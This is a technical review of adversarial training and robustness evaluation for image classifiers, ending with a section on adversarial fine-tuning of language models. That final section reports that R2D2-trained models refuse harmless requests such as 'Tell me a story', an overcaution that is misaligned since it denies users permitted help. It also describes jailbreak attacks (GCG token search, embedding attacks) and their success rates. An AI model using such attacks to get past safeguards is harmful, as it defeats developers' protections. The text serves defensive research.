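| A random half-step, then one gradient step | 64.8% |

Replacing the first of two gradient steps with a random one made the attack stronger, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. The gradient pointed the wrong way but had not vanished, since its average size was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in an ordinary network of the same type.

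The attacks made on this network were also weak against other networks. They fooled an undefended network on 31.1% of images, compared with 39.2% for attacks made on an ordinarily trained version. Training had therefore weakened the attack itself, not just made the network better at recognising it.

To address this, Tramèr and colleagues also trained on adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks, because the network being trained cannot weaken those examples. This reduced the highest error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to 33.4%, but multi-step attacks on the network itself still worked about as well as before.

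By 2018, gradient masking was common in other kinds of defence too. Athalye and colleagues found seven defences that depended on it, and their attacks cut accuracy to 0% for four of them and to 5% and 9% for two others. Some of these defences first processed the image with a step that has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues attacked these by running the step normally in the forward pass and treating it in the backward pass as if it left the image unchanged. In one-step adversarial training, the whole network learns to give misleading gradients. There is no separate step to bypass, so exposing the weakness takes a different kind of attack.

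### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein chose the four attacks in AutoAttack because they have different weaknesses.

The simplest of the four is APGD with the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget, long enough to cross the whole permitted range. It takes 100 steps and checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, then more often. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and goes back to the best point so far. On four well-known robust networks, APGD found a higher loss than PGD did with any of seven fixed step sizes.

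Targeted APGD takes the same kind of steps but uses a different loss, because cross-entropy can stop giving a usable gradient. If *z* stands for the network's raw scores, *p* for the probabilities it derives from them and *y* for the correct class, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is almost certain of the right answer, 1 − *p*ᵧ and all the other probabilities are close to zero. The computer then rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and the attack stops moving. Multiplying all the raw scores by a large number is enough to cause this, although it doesn't change a single decision. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, avoids the problem by dividing one gap between scores by another:

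$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose the correct class scores 10 and the next two classes score 6 and 2. The ratio is −4/8, or −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 if all the scores are multiplied by 100, but the probability of the correct class rises from 98% to a number that the computer rounds to 100%. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

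FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the network's decision, rather than the most harmful change within the budget. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. The attack succeeds if the change it finds is within the budget.

Square Attack uses no gradients at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it as a random search:

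1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour value up or down by the full budget at random.
2. Pick a random square in the image. For each colour, move every value in the square to its upper limit or every value to its lower limit.
3. Run the image through the network. Keep the new square if it reduces the correct class's lead over the next class, and undo it otherwise.
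4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the network makes a mistake or the attack runs out of attempts. AutoAttack allows 5,000.

Squares work well because convolutional networks process an image through small square filters. Against an ordinary ImageNet network, the attack needed an average of 73 attempts with squares and 339 with the same number of scattered pixels.

Square Attack uses only the network's output scores, not its gradients, so gradient masking cannot misdirect it. An MNIST network defended with a method called clean logit pairing kept 62.4% accuracy under one run of PGD, which does use gradients. Its accuracy fell to 4.1% under PGD with 10,000 random starts, and to 6.1% under a single run of Square Attack.

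The table shows how the four attacks did on some of the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested, including two defences published in 2020 by Pang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues. All figures are accuracy in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
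| FGSM, Wong and colleagues | 45.9 | 43.2 | 43.7 | 53.3 | 43.2 | 46.1 |
| PGD, Mądry and colleagues | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

On the FGSM network, the three gradient attacks gave results within three points of each other and Square Attack was the weakest, just as on the PGD network. This is good evidence that Wong and colleagues' short training gave real robustness on CIFAR-10. The pattern was very different on the other two networks. On Pang and colleagues' network, APGD with cross-entropy found hardly any errors, while the targeted version fooled the network on every image. On Xiao and colleagues' network, FAB failed on every image and Square Attack was the strongest.

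Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the strongest possible attack, and researchers still use it that way. Pan and Yao's 2026 benchmark describes it as a rigorous and reliable standard. Their results allow a rough check of AutoAttack, because they also ran the newer CR attack on every network. Across three datasets, the networks' average accuracy under CR was never more than 0.63 points below their average under AutoAttack. For two unstable training methods, ELLE and NuAT, accuracy was several points higher under CR because it missed errors that AutoAttack found. On average, AutoAttack therefore missed little that CR found, though both could miss the same weakness.

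De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) also say, in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, that robustness to strong sets of attacks is enough for many practical uses. They doubt that it is enough where safety is critical, because a stronger attack may still appear.

### How much PGD overstates robustness

Pan and Yao's results also show how misleading PGD can be as the only test. These are average accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all after 100 epochs of training:

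| Training method | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Gap between PGD-50 and AutoAttack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLE | 50.74% | 47.19% | 32.46% | 14.7 |
| SSAT | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33% | 13.1 |
| LIET | 56.69% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 6.0 |
| N-FGSM | 53.64% | 53.07% | 47.77% | 5.3 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 55.05% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 3.7 |
| PGD without averaging | 48.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% | 2.0 |

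Some gap between PGD and AutoAttack results is normal, because AutoAttack uses several losses and PGD uses only one. For 19 of the 21 methods in the benchmark, the gap was between 2.0 and 6.3 points. The other two, SSAT (Kim and colleagues' method of choosing a step length for each image) and ELLE, were far outside that range.

Even normal gaps between PGD and AutoAttack results can change how methods rank. Seven one-step methods scored higher than PGD training with weight averaging under PGD-50, one of them by only 0.01 points, but none did under AutoAttack. Someone who tested only with PGD would have concluded that the methods using less compute were more robust.

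Testing with more PGD steps would have raised suspicion about ELLE but not about SSAT. Going from 10 steps to 50 lowered ELLE's accuracy by 3.6 points and SSAT's by 0.9, about as much as LIET's. SSAT's gap was also consistent, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points under AutoAttack, so all three of its networks probably had the same hidden weakness.

ELLE's results probably include one failed run, which would have scored about 47% under PGD-10, 37% under PGD-50 and 3% under AutoAttack. The failure would have been hard to notice from the PGD-10 scores used to select checkpoints.

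An unusually large gap shows that PGD is missing errors, and that its score for the network should not be trusted.

### Testing a briefly trained network

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) provides a checklist of common mistakes in testing defences. It warns against following the checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item. The tests below combine its advice with the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues described in 2018.

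1. **Use many attack steps, then double the number.** Accuracy should barely change. If it keeps falling, the attack had not finished searching. Many small steps should also do more damage than one large step, and if they don't, the attack is probably getting stuck.
2. **Restart the attack from many random points.** A large drop in accuracy means that harmful changes exist but are hard to reach by following the gradient from any one place.
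3. **Run an attack that uses no gradients.** It should usually do worse than the gradient attacks, and few images should fall to it alone. If it does better, the gradients are probably misleading. Random noise is a simpler version of this test. If 10,000 random changes to an image include a harmful one that PGD missed, PGD is failing.
4. **Transfer attacks from another network.** The other network should be as similar as possible, for example the same architecture with ordinary training. Transferred attacks should do less damage than direct ones. Tramèr and colleagues' figures of 36.3% and 26.6% were a warning because they were the wrong way round.
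5. **Increase the budget until accuracy reaches zero.** With an ℓ∞ budget of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so no network can do better than guessing. If accuracy levels off well above that, the attack is at fault. Kurakin and colleagues' results had this warning sign. As the budget rose from 2/255 to 16/255, accuracy under their one-step attack stayed between 73.5% and 74.5%.
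6. **Measure changes in other norms.** This shows whether robustness extends beyond the training threat model, which it often does not. Gradients can mislead here even when they are reliable in the original norm. At an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts left 36.0% accuracy on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Square Attack left 2.4%.
7. **Train with several random seeds.** This can reveal a method that works in some runs and fails in others, as ELLE apparently did.
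8. **Design an attack for this particular defence.** The tester should ask why existing attacks might fail on the network, then change them accordingly. Tramèr and colleagues did this when they saw that the loss was sharply curved close to each image and added a random step to escape that region. For a network trained with one-step attacks, it makes sense to try smaller changes too, since a collapsed network's weak spots often lie well inside the budget.

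Evaluators should combine results from different attacks image by image. If one attack fools the network on half the images and another fools it on the other half, the network's robust accuracy is zero, even though it scores 50% against each attack alone.

Careful testing can take more compute than short training. AutoAttack's three gradient attacks take up to 1,900 steps per image, with 100 for APGD with cross-entropy and 900 for each of the two targeted attacks. If each step takes one forward and one backward pass, testing all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images can take as much compute as 380 ordinary training epochs, and Square Attack adds to that. Fifteen epochs of FGSM training use the same compute as 30 ordinary epochs. Skipping images that an earlier attack has already fooled saves a good deal of compute, but the images that resist still need the full search. Testing 1,000 images instead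 of 10,000 cuts the compute by 90% but raises the margin of error to about three points either way.

### Proof instead of attack

Every test so far can show only that particular attacks fail. The strongest evidence for low-compute training is the exact search that Wong and colleagues ran on small MNIST networks. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, it certified 96.8% of test images as robust with FGSM training and 96.7% with PGD training.

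The calculation relies on each internal unit in these networks either passing its input on or outputting zero. Once the state of every unit is known, the whole network is linear. A solver can therefore treat each unit as a yes-or-no variable and search for any permitted change to the image that gives a wrong class the highest score. If the solver proves that there is none, the image is safe from every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented.

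The PGD attack overstated the robustness of both networks. With 50 steps and ten restarts, it gave the FGSM-trained network a score of 97.5%, 0.7 points above the exact figure, and the PGD-trained network 97.7%, about one point above.

The MNIST result has several limits. The networks were tiny, with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters and one layer of 100 units. The solver is too slow for larger networks because the number of possible combinations of switches grows exponentially with the number of units. MNIST's almost black-and-white images are also unusually easy to defend. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a proof of this kind covers only the images tested.

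The most important limit is that Wong and colleagues trained both networks at a budget of 0.3 but could verify them only at 0.1, because the calculation took too long at 0.3. At the full budget, AutoAttack gives less favourable results. Croce and Hein measured 82.9% accuracy for an FGSM-trained MNIST network from Wong and colleagues, compared with the 88.8% originally reported, while the PGD network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 89.6% to 88.5%. Square Attack reduced the FGSM network's accuracy to 83.1%, while the best gradient attack reduced it to 86.3%. This gap is weaker evidence of gradient masking than it would normally be, because Square Attack was the strongest attack, or tied for it, on all nine MNIST networks in the evaluation. The FGSM network that Croce and Hein tested also had slightly lower clean accuracy than the one in the original paper, so it may have been a different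 version.

Faster methods of proof give looser bounds. Interval bound propagation calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. In the first layer, a unit with weights *w* can move by at most ε × Σ|*w*ᵢ| in either direction, and the method carries these limits forward layer by layer. If the correct class has the highest score even in the worst case, no allowed change to the image can alter the prediction. In most networks the limits become too wide to be useful, because the method does not use the fact that the units cannot all take their worst values at once.

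Training can keep those limits narrow. De Palma and colleagues added interval bounds to the loss in one-step training on common image datasets and found that, with suitable tuning, this prevented catastrophic overfitting. In a few settings, the resulting networks withstood attacks as well as or better than networks trained with five-step PGD, and were much easier to verify. On common image benchmarks, though, the robustness that researchers can prove is often still far below what the best networks show under attack.

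## How much ordinary accuracy is lost, and what do extra epochs buy?

Long adversarial training at 8/255 usually lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 8 to 10 points, and short schedules often lose several points more. Extra epochs recover some of this loss and, with PGD training, add robustness. These gains shrink as training continues, and after roughly 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, further training makes the network less robust on new images.

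### Why robustness can cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, described a simple task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label *y*, either +1 or −1, and *d* + 1 features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

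The first feature usually indicates the correct label. Each of the other, weak features is almost pure noise, with a tiny shift η towards the correct label. Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise, so a classifier that uses only their average is more than 99% accurate once η reaches 3/√*d*. With *d* = 10,000 weak features, a shift of 0.03 is enough.

An attacker who can move every feature by 2η, or 0.06 in this example, turns each shift from +η*y* to −η*y*. The weak features then look exactly as if they came from the other class. For any attacker at least this strong, Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − *q* has

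$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\, q$$

Suppose *p* is 95% and the classifier's clean accuracy is 99%, so *q* is 1%. In 5% of clean examples, the first feature points to the wrong class and the weak features point to the right one. The classifier is wrong on only 1% of all examples, so it can follow the first feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. The attack creates the same conflict in the other 95% of examples, except that now the first feature is right. The classifier gets at most a fifth of those right, which is 19% of all examples. Making its clean errors on other examples would not raise this limit.

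A classifier that uses only the first feature scores 95% with or without the attack. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy fails on at least 81% of attacked examples. More data does not remove this tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, because it is part of the task itself. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, by contrast, enough examples make a robust classifier possible.

### Whether real images have this conflict

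The proof holds only if an attacker can make one class look like the other. To check whether the usual budgets allow this on four image datasets, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the smallest distance was 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 54 brightness steps. Moving both images 8 steps towards each other would close only 16 of those steps. In SVHN, the closest pair was about 24 steps apart after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

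If every two classes are at least 2*r* apart, a perfect classifier exists for any budget below *r*. It assigns each input to the class whose nearest possible member is closest. An image altered within that budget is still closer to its own class than to any other, so it is classified correctly. On this basis, Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not inherent in image classification.

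However, constructing their classifier requires every possible image of each class, which no training set provides. The proof shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it from 50,000 photographs. Tsipras and colleagues had also argued that, even if a perfect classifier exists, networks may get part of their accuracy from fragile features, and that adversarial training removes those features.

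Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that much of the loss in ordinary accuracy occurs because adversarially trained networks generalise badly. Their CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD classified 99.8% of unmodified training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images, compared with 100% and 93.8% after ordinary training. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the PGD network's clean test accuracy to 85.2% and changed its robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.2% to 57.9%.

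Even with dropout, the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy was more than eight points below that of ordinary training. The robust network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on synthetic images came much closer, with 93.3% clean accuracy. That network was larger and its images came from generators trained on CIFAR-10, but the result makes it hard to argue that robustness at 8/255 must lower clean accuracy by ten points.

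### Choosing between clean and robust accuracy

With a fixed dataset and network, a trainer still has to choose how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, the loss that Bartoldson and colleagues used, makes this choice explicit. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the fact that an attack can succeed on an image for two reasons. The network may already get the clean image wrong, or it may get it right but with the decision boundary inside the budget. TRADES has a term for each:

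$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\, L(f(x),\, y) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x),\, f(x'))\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second compares the network's predictions on the clean and altered images, without using the correct label. A larger 1/λ pushes the decision boundary further from the images but lowers accuracy on clean ones.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs at each of ten settings and attacked it with 20-step PGD. These are five of them:

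| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight increases, robust accuracy improves less for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 gains about four points of robust accuracy per point lost, while raising it from 3 to 5 gains less than half a point. On MNIST, an easier task, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point over the same range of weights.

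The perturbation budget used in training also affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy. When Jeddi and colleagues raised it from 8/255 to 10/255 in their ten-epoch CIFAR-100 runs, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose by 1.8 points and clean accuracy fell by 1.6.

A drop in clean accuracy may therefore reflect a different balance between clean and robust accuracy rather than too short a run. To measure how much clean accuracy is lost by training briefly, we need to compare short and long runs with about the same robust accuracy.

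### What short runs lose

Wong and colleagues provide several such pairs for CIFAR-10. The long runs in this table are figures they took from earlier papers:

| Run | Network | Passes over the data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, long | Wide ResNet | 26 | 85.96% | 46.33% |
| Free, short | PreAct ResNet18 | 12 | 78.38% | 46.18% |
| FGSM, short | PreAct ResNet18 | 30 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
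| PGD-7, long | Wide ResNet | 205 | 87.30% | 45.80% |
| PGD-7, short | PreAct ResNet18 | 40 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The short Free run has 7.6 points less clean accuracy than the long one and almost the same robust accuracy. The long run also used a much larger network, and the robustness tests differed. The short runs were tested against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, the long Free network against 20 steps and ten restarts, and the long PGD network against 20 steps and no restarts. The weaker tests inflate the long runs' robust accuracy but don't affect their clean accuracy.

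The loss in clean accuracy seems to come from shortening Free training to 12 passes, and another method might not lose as much. The smaller network probably does not explain most of the gap, because the FGSM run used the same network and reached 83.8% clean accuracy, 5.4 points more than the short Free run, with the same robustness. Too few weight updates cannot be the reason either, since the short Free run made about three times as many as the FGSM run. However, the short Free run trained on the same images eight times in a row and used a lower maximum learning rate.

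In the PGD-7 pair, by contrast, the short run lost 4.8 points of clean accuracy but gained 4.9 points of robust accuracy. Raising the TRADES weight from 1 to 4 has a similar effect on a single network (4.1 points lost and 5.6 gained) with no change in training length. This pair is therefore poor evidence that short training lowers clean accuracy.

For FGSM, the closest long run comes from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, by Leslie Rice and colleagues. At its best point in the 200-epoch run, their network had 86.4% clean and 46.3% robust accuracy. That is 2.6 points more clean accuracy than Wong and colleagues got in 30 epochs, at nearly the same robustness. But the longer run used a smaller attack step, a weaker test and perhaps a larger network.

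#### ImageNet

The ImageNet comparison is cleaner, because Wong and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and the same strong PGD test for both methods:

| Budget | FGSM, 15 passes: clean | FGSM, 15 passes: robust | Free, 23 passes: clean | Free, 23 passes: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 60.90% | 43.43% | 64.37% | 43.28% |
| 4/255 | 55.45% | 30.18% | 60.42% | 31.08% |

The FGSM networks have 3.5 and 5.0 points less clean accuracy. At 4/255, the FGSM network is also slightly less robust, so it did not trade clean accuracy for robustness. FGSM also trained mostly on resized images, with a different learning rate schedule and a different attack, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the lost accuracy comes from the eight missing passes.

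Jeddi and colleagues report that ordinary training gives a ResNet-50 76.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet. The FGSM run at 2/255 therefore lost 15.1 points. Jeddi and colleagues' fine-tuned network kept 69.5% clean accuracy and 43.0% under a 20-step attack, so at least 8.6 of those 15.1 points came from the training recipe and were not necessary for that level of robustness. Avoiding that loss required a full ordinary training run before fine-tuning.

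#### Changing only the length

Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 sweep suits this question because only the number of epochs changes within each method, but they published its clean accuracies only as a graph. For ImageNet at 4/255, they list identical clean accuracies for their five- and ten-pass Free runs, 49.87% with one step size and 50.48% with the other, which looks like a copying error. Whichever run length those figures belong to, clean accuracy was about ten points lower than in the 23-pass run.

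Croce and Hein adversarially fine-tuned an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which had nine points more clean accuracy after fifteen epochs than after three, and was also more robust. When a run is this short, more epochs improve both measures. A network that is already robust has less clean accuracy to lose, and Croce and Hein's robust ImageNet networks lost between two and eight points in one epoch of fine-tuning.

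### When extra epochs stop helping

For PGD training of a PreAct ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy passes 45% at 10 epochs and reaches 50.7% at 40, a gain of more than five points. Rice and colleagues got 53.3% from the same architecture at the best point of a 200-epoch run, less than three points higher. Part of that difference comes from their easier test, which used ten PGD steps instead of 50 with restarts. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao, that change in the number of steps alone raised measured robust accuracy by one to two points for PGD-trained networks.

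Extra epochs also add little robustness when only the schedule changes. Rice and colleagues normally first cut the learning rate at epoch 100, and robustness peaked soon afterwards. When they moved that cut to epoch 60, the best robust accuracy was 52.6%, only 0.7 points lower. Cuts at epochs 70, 80 and 90 gave results in between, without a steady trend.

Training past the peak in robustness reduces it, an effect called robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues found on every dataset they tried. In the table, "best" is the most robust point of the run and "final" is the average of the last five epochs. The perturbation budget is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets.

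| Dataset | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robustness fell by seven or eight points, so someone watching only clean accuracy would have kept training. The ImageNet run, which started from a released robust network, was very noisy, but both clean and robust accuracy fell.

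Overfitting can also begin early. When Rice and colleagues trained on SVHN against ℓ2 attacks, test robustness began to fall after the ninth epoch, long before the first cut in the learning rate. A short schedule would therefore have lost little robustness in that experiment.

### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to save the network as it was at its most robust epoch. In the CIFAR-10 run, this raises robust accuracy by 8.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by half a point. Choosing the epoch on the test images would bias the result, so Rice and colleagues chose it using 1,000 images set aside from the training set. The PreAct ResNet18 they picked this way had 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% at the epoch that did best on the test images.

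Most of the apparent progress since 2017 disappears when plain PGD training is stopped early. TRADES had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 47% for Mądry and colleagues' PGD network, which was trained well past its peak. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 57.7% under the same 20-step attack. The published TRADES code also stops early, one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

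Other standard methods for reducing overfitting did worse than early stopping. Rice and colleagues tried penalizing large weights, blanking out patches of the images and blending pairs of images, each with its best setting. These networks ended training with between 44.8% and 51.2% robust accuracy. Only extra data made a clear difference. With 500,000 additional images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, robust accuracy reached 59.8% at the best epoch.

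Early stopping still requires a long run, because the best epoch came after the first 100 and the trainer has to go past it to know that it was the best. A cyclic schedule can avoid this, as in Rice and colleagues' 50-epoch FGSM run, but only if it is the right length. Stretching a cyclic schedule to 300 epochs made both the best and the final networks worse.

### Averaging the weights

Another remedy is to use a running average of the weights, like the one in Pan's guard, instead of the latest weights. Averaging probably helps by cancelling some of the adjustments that fit individual batches.

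Pan and Yao's benchmark lists PGD training with and without averaging, for 100 epochs each:

| Dataset | Without averaging: clean | Without averaging: AutoAttack | With averaging: clean | With averaging: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.35% | 44.33% | 82.36% | 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.11% | 21.44% | 57.62% | 26.90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 51.37% | 17.04% | 48.07% | 19.77% |

Averaging raises robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.7 to 6.2 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 to 3.3 points. On CIFAR-10, it loses much less clean accuracy per point of robustness gained than raising the TRADES weight does. Under 20-step PGD, averaging raised robust accuracy by 7.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.0. In a similar range of clean accuracy, raising the TRADES weight from 2 to 5 added 2.4 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 3.5.

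The gain also comes on top of any from early stopping, because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the best validation result in every run. Its exact size is less certain, because they write that they applied both averaging and label smoothing to every method but list PGD without averaging as a separate entry. If that entry also lacked label smoothing, part of the six-point gain came from label smoothing.

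### High clean accuracy can be a bad sign

Among the fast methods in the benchmark, some of those with the best clean accuracy are among the least robust. These are results on CIFAR-100, again after 100 epochs:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SSAT | 66.79% | 18.83% |
| GAT | 65.52% | 22.06% |
| FGSM-PCO | 64.45% | 19.97% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 57.62% | 26.90% |
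| FGSM-PGI | 56.61% | 26.29% |
| LIET | 50.47% | 26.64% |

SSAT has nine points more clean accuracy than averaged PGD and eight points less robustness. GAT, which adds a guiding term to its attack, and FGSM-PCO, which treats preventing the collapse as a separate optimisation problem, also have higher clean accuracy and lower robustness than averaged PGD. The gap in clean accuracy is wider on Tiny-ImageNet, where SSAT has 59.8% clean accuracy and 11.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.1% and 19.8% for averaged PGD.

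The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, GAT had 2.7 points more clean accuracy than averaged PGD and 1.3 points less robust accuracy, which many users would accept. On Tiny-ImageNet, GAT's robust accuracy was only 11.3%.

A fast method can also keep its robust accuracy but lose clean accuracy, which is easier to overlook. LIET nearly matched averaged PGD under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 in a third of the time, but its clean accuracy was 7.2 points lower. The clean accuracy gap was 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on Tiny-ImageNet. Both methods trained for 100 epochs, so the number of epochs doesn't explain the gap. FGSM-PGI, which also takes one attack step, came within about a point of averaged PGD on both clean and AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100, so training with a one-step attack doesn't have to lower clean accuracy by seven points.

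## Do short adversarial fine-tuning runs protect language models?

Short adversarial fine-tuning protects language models fairly well against attacks like those used in training, but much less well against others. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that 780 weight updates, which take less than an hour on one data-centre graphics card, reduced the success rate of one strong attack on Mistral-7B from 87.5% to 17.5%. A different attack still succeeded 77.5% of the time. Some models trained this way also refuse harmless requests.

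### Why text is harder to attack and to defend

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply.

An attacker can shift an image's pixel values slightly, and PGD-7 does this in seven steps. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The attacker can only swap one token for another, and so has to search through combinations. GCG, the best-known search method, uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens and then tries them on the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) puts a standard GCG run at 500 steps with 512 trials each, or 256,000 trials for one prompt.

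Text also has no natural perturbation budget. An attacker can rewrite the whole prompt, so a model that resists one kind of change may not resist others.

Fine-tuning is usually short. Sets of harmful requests are also small, so one epoch of a method described below takes only 18 weight updates, compared with 391 for an epoch on CIFAR-10.

### R2D2: training against text attacks

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found that GCG needed 20 minutes to attack a single request to a 7-billion-parameter model. Their training method, R2D2, avoids starting each search from scratch:

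1. Keep a pool of 180 attacked requests, each with a harmful reply that the attack is trying to produce.
2. For each weight update, draw eight requests from the pool and improve each attack with five steps of GCG against the current model.
3. Update the weights on these eight requests and on ordinary conversations.
4. Every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

Mazeika and colleagues took the idea of reusing attacks from "free" adversarial training. The loss has three terms:

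$$L = -\log\left(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\right)\; -\;\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)\; +\; L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Here *x* is the attacked request, *t* is the harmful reply, and *f* is the probability the model assigns to a reply. The first term makes the harmful reply less likely, and the second makes a refusal more likely. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

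Training took 500 updates and 16 hours on eight A100 graphics cards, or 128 GPU-hours. It used each attack in the pool about 22 times on average. After training, GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with conventional safety training. Robustness improved less against attacks that differ from GCG. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, the model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without R2D2.

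MT-Bench scores did not reveal a serious loss of usefulness in the R2D2 model. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as the harmful ones used in training. The R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them, while Zephyr-7B, an ordinary model built from the same base, answered all 40. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", so it had partly learned to refuse a style of wording.

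The R2D2 model scored 61.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, slightly above Zephyr's 60.3%. The standard version of the test leaves out the chat format that surrounds a user's message in normal use. With the chat format, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 questions.

### CAT and CAPO: training against changes to embeddings

Before its first layer, a language model turns each token into an embedding, as CLIP does with a whole image. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so an attack can follow the gradient as PGD does with pixels. CAT, one of two methods that Xhonneux and colleagues built on this idea, works as follows:

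1. Take a harmful request *x*, a safe reply *y* ("Sorry, I can't do that") and a harmful reply *ŷ*.
2. Take ten gradient steps that change the request's embeddings to make *ŷ* more likely, keeping the change to each token within a small budget.
3. Update the weights to make *y* more likely and *ŷ* less likely under this attack.
4. Include seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request.

The loss uses the same three ideas as R2D2, with δ for the change to the embeddings and *u* for ordinary conversations:

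$$L = -\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) + \log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with its original version, θ₀:

$$L = \left(\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

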